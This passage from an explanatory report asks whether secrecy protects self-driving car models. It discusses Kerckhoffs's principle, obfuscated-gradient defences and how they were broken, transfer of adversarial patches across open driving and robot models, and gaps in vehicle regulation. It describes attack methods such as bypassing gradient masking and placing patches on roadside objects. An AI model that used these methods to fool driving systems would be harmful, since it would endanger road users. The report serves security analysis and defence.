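| Equipment (specialised) | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **26** | **15** |
| **Feasibility** | **Very low** | **Medium** |

Secrecy also delays attackers. If an attacker needs 90 days to extract a model and prepare an attack, and the maker replaces the model every 60 days, the attack will always target an old version. Secrecy protects the maker's investment in improving the model too, because rivals who cannot copy it have to pay for their own development.

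The argument's weakness is that the 11 points last only as long as the model stays secret. One leak removes them for the whole fleet and raises the attack's feasibility from very low to medium, even though the cars haven't changed. The Berlin students' work on Tesla's computer and the cases of engineers who took files suggest that such leaks are realistic. Updating the model helps only if attacks developed on the old version fail on the new one, which is doubtful when the developer continues training the same network.

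### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers faced this problem long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, including that a cipher must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Only the key, a short secret that its users can change, has to stay hidden. Claude Shannon later summarized this principle as "the enemy knows the system". Secrets leak, so designers should depend only on the ones that are easiest to replace.

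A driving model's architecture resembles a cipher's design, and its weights resemble the key. But weights make a poor key, so the analogy gives only limited support for publishing the layer list and guarding the weights.

| | Cipher key | Weights of a driving model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 bytes | About 10 GB for 10 billion one-byte parameters |
| Replacing it after a leak | Generate a new random number | Retrain, test again and update the fleet |
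| Value of a near match to a thief | None | A surrogate that may fool the original |
| What ordinary use reveals | Practically nothing | Inputs and outputs for training a copy |

After a leak, a maker that retrains the same design on the same footage could end up with a model that existing attacks still fool. In Maia and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, adversarial examples made on one network fooled another with the same architecture and different weights 80% of the time on average.

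Run-time settings, such as a detector's confidence threshold, are more like a cryptographic key because a developer can change them without retraining. But a threshold has only a few sensible values, so an attacker can prepare for all of them.

*Bridging Machine Learning and Cryptography in Defence Against Adversarial Attacks* describes a 2018 classifier with a block that depends on a secret key. The attacker may know the architecture and the training data but not that block, and the design does not address an attacker who also has the key. In a car, the key would have to be stored in the same computer as the weights, and if the developer trained the network for one key, changing the key would require retraining.

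Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrecy. Governments keep some of their ciphers secret, and may still design them to remain secure if disclosed. A carmaker can likewise design the car as though its model were public and still keep the model secret. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, examined threats to machine learning using the principles for secure computers that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, which include open design.

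### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Hiding a model stops an attacker from computing its gradient. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that a missing gradient can give little protection. They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which made the gradient useless without making the model much harder to fool.

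Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 32. Changing a pixel from 100 to 101 leaves the rounded value at 96, so the output does not change, the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. The attacker can get around this by treating the rounding as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient, then testing the result with the rounding in place. Using methods like this, the three researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

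Secrecy can also mislead carmakers. A carmaker that tests its model only with attacks prepared on other models learns how well outsiders can attack it without access, but much less about how easily the model can be fooled.

Researchers now expect a defence to be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from a document collection, credits Carlini and colleagues with the usual formulation, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. On this view, tests that use only older attacks establish nothing. Even a minimal attack optimised against the study's own defence made it look considerably worse than the earlier tests had. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), on defences for language models, also assumes that the attacker knows the design, citing Kerckhoffs.

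A white-box test, in which the attacker has the model's weights, gives the maker a worst case, and any benefit from secrecy then counts as an extra margin. This standard may look too strict for cars, because someone attacking a car with a sticker rarely has the weights. Training a network to resist white-box attacks also often makes it less accurate on ordinary images, but a maker can run the test without training the model that way.

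*The Attacker Moves Second* also allows for defences that rely on the amount of computation needed to break them, if that amount is beyond current technology. A defence that a cluster of graphics chips could break in 24 hours does not qualify. By that test, size alone protects a network with 10 billion parameters against BarraCUDA, which would take 1,000 machines more than a century, but not against someone who obtains the decryption key.

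### What secrecy costs investigators, owners and testers

Security measures that protect a driving model can also block legitimate access to the car's data. According to the Chaos Computer Club abstract of the Berlin students' talk, Tesla's security shields its models from competitors but also hinders access to camera recordings and other sensor data that could help investigate crashes.

Such data can determine the outcome of a lawsuit. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida. The plaintiffs' expert had recovered from the car's Autopilot computer crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

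None of this requires a maker to publish its model. Recordings and weights are separate files, so a maker can encrypt them with different keys and give investigators only the recordings. Some security measures also benefit owners, since better protection would have kept the previous owner's deleted video private.

Recordings show what the cameras captured and what the car did, but not always why the car did it. To find out whether a shadow caused a car to brake, an investigator would want to rerun the model on the same images with the shadow removed. If the maker runs this test in its own laboratory, the investigator has to trust the company under investigation. Giving the investigator supervised access to the model would avoid that without making the weights public.

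Type approval, the process by which an authority clears a vehicle design for sale, already works on similar terms. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's vehicle cybersecurity rules, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), require makers to give the approval authority enough information for its checks, including trade secrets, and require the authority to treat it as confidential. Material that the maker keeps but opens for inspection must remain available for at least ten years after production ends. The regulation also requires cars to support forensic analysis of attempted or successful cyber-attacks, but this requirement does not cover crashes without an attacker.

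Independent testers have fewer rights. For example, the team that tested traffic-sign attacks on production cars could not look inside the cars to find out why most of the attacks failed. Wong and colleagues propose a public leaderboard on which researchers would attack and defend driving agents under identical simulated conditions. The leaderboard would need open agents, and as far as Wong and colleagues know, nobody uses the three they attacked in a real vehicle. Public testing would therefore teach researchers a lot about models that are not used on the road. Regulation No. 155 does require authorities to test sample vehicles, concentrating on risks the maker's own assessment rated high, so a risk the maker rated low may get little attention.

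### Driving models that are already public

Some developers have published their driving software for years. Comma.ai publishes the code and trained models of openpilot, driver-assistance software that car owners run on an add-on device. Anyone can therefore download the weights of a model that steers cars on public roads. Baidu publishes Apollo except for components such as its localisation filter, and the Autoware project publishes a complete driving system. Wong and colleagues list nine open-source agents from a simulator competition, published between 2019 and 2023.

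Larger models followed. NVIDIA (2026) launched its open Alpamayo family in January 2026 and mentioned the carmakers JLR and Lucid and the ride-hailing company Uber among those it could serve. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet from August, gives the following details:

| | Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 34 billion |
| Training video | 80,000 hours | About 115,000 hours |
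| Weights | Public | Public since 4 August 2026 |
| Training video available to outsiders | No | No |

NVIDIA's first releases of its driving models were for research and development, but it now lets companies adapt, sell and redistribute all the models. Developers had downloaded them more than 600,000 times by August. NVIDIA separately publishes 1,700 hours of driving data under a more restrictive licence.

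These are teacher models for data centres, and cars would run smaller students distilled from them. Someone who downloads Alpamayo therefore does not get the exact model in any vehicle, but may get something close to the teacher it was distilled from.

### When many cars share a base model

If a maker fine-tunes a public model, keeping the result secret may hide less than the maker expects. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested this on image classifiers. A backbone is the pre-trained part of a network, which developers adapt to their own task. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, the researchers trained 352 models from 21 families of backbones, using four fine-tuning methods and four datasets.

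They then attacked each model, assuming several levels of knowledge about it. Adversarial examples made on the public backbone alone succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks, and transferred much better than a strong black-box attack that could query the target many times. Having the backbone's weights helped an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about the target, including its fine-tuning data and method. The result also weakens the argument about updates, because a model fine-tuned from its predecessor is related to it in much the same way as these targets were to the public backbone.

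*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets a harder goal for an attacker with the same access. The adversarial examples must push any model built on the public encoder towards one chosen wrong answer, even after fine-tuning.

Models that control machines can have the same problem. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, attacked models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. The team made its patches with access to a single model and reports that they also worked on other models, including fine-tuned variants. The team explains the transfer by comparing the models' internal features, the numbers a network computes from an image before choosing an action. If the target's features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's, then

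‖Δg‖ ≥ σ‖Δz‖ − ε,

where Δz is the change that the patch causes in the surrogate's features and Δg the change in the target's. σ is the least that the linear function stretches any direction, and ε is the error of the approximation. With σ = 0.5, ε = 1 and a change of 10 in the surrogate, the target's features must change by at least 4.

In the team's measurements, a linear function explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. The guarantee may still be weak in practice, because a function of so many dimensions probably shrinks some directions almost to zero, which makes σ very small. The attack experiments are better evidence than the formula.

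Driving models can be vulnerable to the same patch even if they weren't derived from the same model. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested three open models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. They put patches on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard. The attacker only needed to query the model while adjusting the patch, without access to its gradients.

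The patches steered the output as intended in 78.5% to 89.1% of video frames on the model they were made for and 64.7% to 79.4% on other models, which means they kept 73% to 91% of their success. In 2020 the comparable ratio for steering models was about 4%, so a maker gains far less by hiding which of these newer models it uses.

The team attributes the transfer largely to related image encoders and describes OmniDrive, whose encoder differs more, as partly isolated. But OmniDrive's vulnerability score was 0.810, close to the 0.82 of Dolphins, the most exposed model. A gap that small among only three models is not enough evidence that a different encoder helps.

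A common base also has an advantage, because developers could harden it once for everyone. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune a public encoder so that one version stays robust across many tasks without losing accuracy on ordinary images. If that works for driving, publishing the hardened base would protect more cars than hiding each maker's version of a weak one.

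It is unclear how far these results apply to Alpamayo. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, while a distilled student is trained only to imitate the teacher's outputs or features and may have a different architecture. None of these studies tested whether a patch made to fool a driving teacher also fools its student.

### What the rules require

Regulation No. 155 is the main binding text. It has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, but the United States is not a party to the agreement behind it. Manufacturers must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each vehicle type and put proportionate protections in place. Annex 5 lists the threats that every assessment must cover, including several relevant to the theft of a driving model.

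| Entry in Annex 5 | Required protection | Relevance to a driving model |
|---|---|---|
| 19.1, extraction of proprietary software | Access control | Covers the program, and arguably the weights |
| 19.3, extraction of cryptographic keys | Secure key storage | Covers the key that decrypts the weights |
| 9.1, root access by an unprivileged user | Prevention and detection of unauthorised access | Covers the route that the Berlin students took |
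| 7.1, interception, radiation and monitoring of communications | Protection of confidential data sent to or from the vehicle | Does not clearly cover a chip's own emissions |
| 1.1 and 3.1, abuse of access by staff | Controls on back-end servers | May not cover the computers used for training |

No entry in Annex 5 mentions a trained model or describes copying one from its inputs and outputs. In the TaskMaster study, a passenger recovered a localisation filter's settings without extracting any software. Unlike Annex 5, Gupta and Passerone include model extraction and side channels among their eight attacks on vehicle vision. Annex 5 also omits adversarial stickers on road signs, and its nearest example is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. However, makers must also consider any other relevant risk, so an approval authority could ask about all of these.

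The other texts leave similar gaps:

- **ISO/SAE 21434** sets out a process for finding and treating risks. Britain's approval authority, in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, notes that the requirements of Regulation No. 155 map closely onto it. The maker decides what counts as an asset, and may include the weights or leave them out.
- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, concerns the safety of AI in road vehicles. It deals with errors in an AI component that could cause harm, rather than with theft.
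- **GB 44495-2024**, China's mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Its data rules concern such things as keys, personal information and safety-critical settings.
- **The EU AI Act**, as adopted in 2024, comes closest. Article 15 tells providers of high-risk systems to guard against adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks", which would include many forms of model extraction. But most of the Act does not apply directly to vehicles under type approval. Instead, the European Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A recital, part of the Act's introductory text, mentions model theft by name, but only for the most powerful general-purpose models.

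For cryptography, Regulation No. 155 follows something like Kerckhoffs's principle. Vehicle makers must use cryptographic modules that meet consensus standards, whose designs are normally public, or justify using others. The regulation has no equivalent requirement for driving models, such as a duty to show how the car would behave if an attacker had the weights.
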